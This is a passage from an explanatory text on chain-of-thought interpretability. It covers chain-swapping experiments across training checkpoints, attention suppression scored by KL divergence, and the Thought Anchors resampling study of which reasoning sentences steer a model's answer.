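Dalton also gave each checkpoint chains written by the others. On 77 problems, all three checkpoints answered more accurately with a chain from the final checkpoint than with one from either earlier checkpoint. Given the same chain, the three did about equally well. Later training therefore seems to have improved the model's chains more than its ability to use them.

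However, the better chains may have contained more correct results. In a separate test with 100 problems, the SFT checkpoint got 90% right using its own chains, and the final checkpoint got 97% right using its own. When given the SFT chains, cut off just before the answer, the two checkpoints got 89% and 91% right. With the final checkpoint's chains, cut off in the same way, they got 96% and 95% right. The readers nearly always did about as well as the writer, which would happen whether they calculated from the chain or just picked out its result.

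The two checkpoints did not need these chains, since they answered 99% and 98% of the same problems correctly without one. But when they were given a chain, it clearly affected their answers. Dalton gave them chains that led to a wrong answer on ten problems that both could solve without a chain. The SFT checkpoint repeated the error on all ten, and the final checkpoint repeated it on seven and recovered on three. With only two-thirds of a chain, accuracy fell to between 17% and 22%, perhaps because the most recent text contained partial results that the models gave as the answer.

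Earlier work suggests how a model could follow its chain on one problem and override it on another. In 2024, Dutta and colleagues studied Llama 2 on questions that require several logical steps. According to Pan and colleagues, who call the result a "functional rift", the model worked toward an answer directly from the question while also following the written steps, and the two routes merged in later layers. Such a model doesn't fit in a single column of the carry table, because its answer depends on which route has more influence.

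### Blocking attention to part of a chain

Attention suppression tests whether later text depends on a passage, without changing any words in the chain. The experimenter runs the model on a fixed chain and blocks all later tokens from attending to the passage in every layer. The model then predicts each later token from all the preceding text except that passage.

Researchers measure the effect of the block by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions without it and with it. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities of each possible next token before and after blocking, the divergence is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all tokens. It is zero when the predictions are identical. Suppose a model gives the digit 1 a probability of 90% and the digit 0 a probability of 10%, and blocking makes them equally likely. The divergence is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about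 0.37.

Dalton divided chains into short passages, such as sentences, headings and bullet points, and calculated an importance score for each one:

1. Average the divergence over the tokens of each later passage.
2. Take the largest of these averages.
3. Average the divergence over the tokens of the final answer.
4. Use the larger of the results from steps 2 and 3.

Passages that add a carry to a column had higher scores in the DPO and final checkpoints than in the SFT checkpoint. Formatting and repetitions of the problem had low scores in all three. But a passage could influence predictions without improving accuracy. The DPO checkpoint was sensitive to carries, yet its chains did not make it more accurate. A passage can also score high if blocking it changes the predictions without making the correct answer less likely.

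The dependence was mostly local. In the final checkpoint, blocking a passage changed predictions for the next passage by 1.42 on average, but by only 0.02 for passages at least eleven places later. A chain of running results would show this pattern, but so would any ordinary text, because each sentence depends heavily on the one before. The effect on the next passage had almost doubled from 0.75 in the SFT checkpoint, so some of the increase for carries may reflect a general rise in sensitivity to recent text.

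Dalton then let the models write their own continuations while the block stayed in place. Blocking only the passage that used a carry did little more damage than blocking a random passage, probably because the line before usually stated the carry too. Blocking both that passage and the line before it did much more damage. The table shows the share of answers that were entirely correct.

| Blocked text | SFT checkpoint | DPO checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
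|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 78.6% | 92.9% |
| Two random passages | 89.3% | 71.4% | 78.6% |
| The lines that computed and used a carry | 57.1% | 60.7% | 53.6% |

The written carry clearly mattered, even though the models could still read the original digits. But these results don't show that reinforcement learning made it matter more. Blocking the carry lowered accuracy more than blocking random passages did, by 32 points in the SFT checkpoint and 25 in the final one. Dalton focuses on the digit in the carry's own column, where only the final checkpoint showed a clear effect. Blocking the two lines also changed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so part of the accuracy loss may have come from disrupting the text in general.

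### The sentences that steer a chain

Dalton adapted attention suppression from Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), who studied longer chains on competition mathematics in *Thought Anchors*. They analysed 20 chains, averaging 144 sentences each, from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and looked for sentences with an unusually large influence on what followed.

The main method was resampling, in which the model wrote 100 continuations from just before a sentence and another 100 from just after it. The comparison used only those continuations from the first group in which the model replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning. If the two groups' final answers differed a lot, the sentence counted as important. By this measure, sentences that state a plan or express doubt mattered more than calculations. Under forced answering, by contrast, calculations changed the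 immediate answer most.

One problem was to find how many binary digits are needed to write the hexadecimal number 66666. The model first calculated 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five hexadecimal digits. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero. In sentence 13, the model set out to convert the number to decimal, and its chance of reaching the right answer rose sharply. Forced answering missed this rise because the model had not yet done the calculations that produced the answer.

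Later steps could read calculations as state even though resampling gives the calculations low importance, because the method finds the places where a model could have continued differently. In the five-cup construction, each order of the cups follows from the one before, so the transformer would write the same order every time an experimenter resampled it. Resampling would never produce a different sentence to compare, even though every later step needs the result.

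Bogdan and colleagues used attention suppression to measure direct dependence between sentences. In sentence 32 of the same chain, the model converted the hexadecimal number to 419,430 in decimal. Blocking attention to that sentence had a marked effect on sentences 46 and 59, where the model decided to check the conversion and then confirmed it, so the later text drew on a result stored many sentences earlier. Across all 20 chains, however, the effects of suppression and resampling were only weakly correlated (0.20 on average). Bogdan and colleagues point out that resampling includes indirect effects, while suppression forces the model to process input unlike anything in its training.

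Researchers found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks, although a sentence's position in the chain also affects how much attention it receives. Disabling these heads lowered accuracy more than disabling random ones.

Most of the constructions have nothing that corresponds to a plan, because the weights already specify the procedure. Zhu and colleagues note that a general-purpose model first has to determine which kind of program to run. In the hexadecimal example, sentence 13 selected the procedure, and the sentences after it stored the results.
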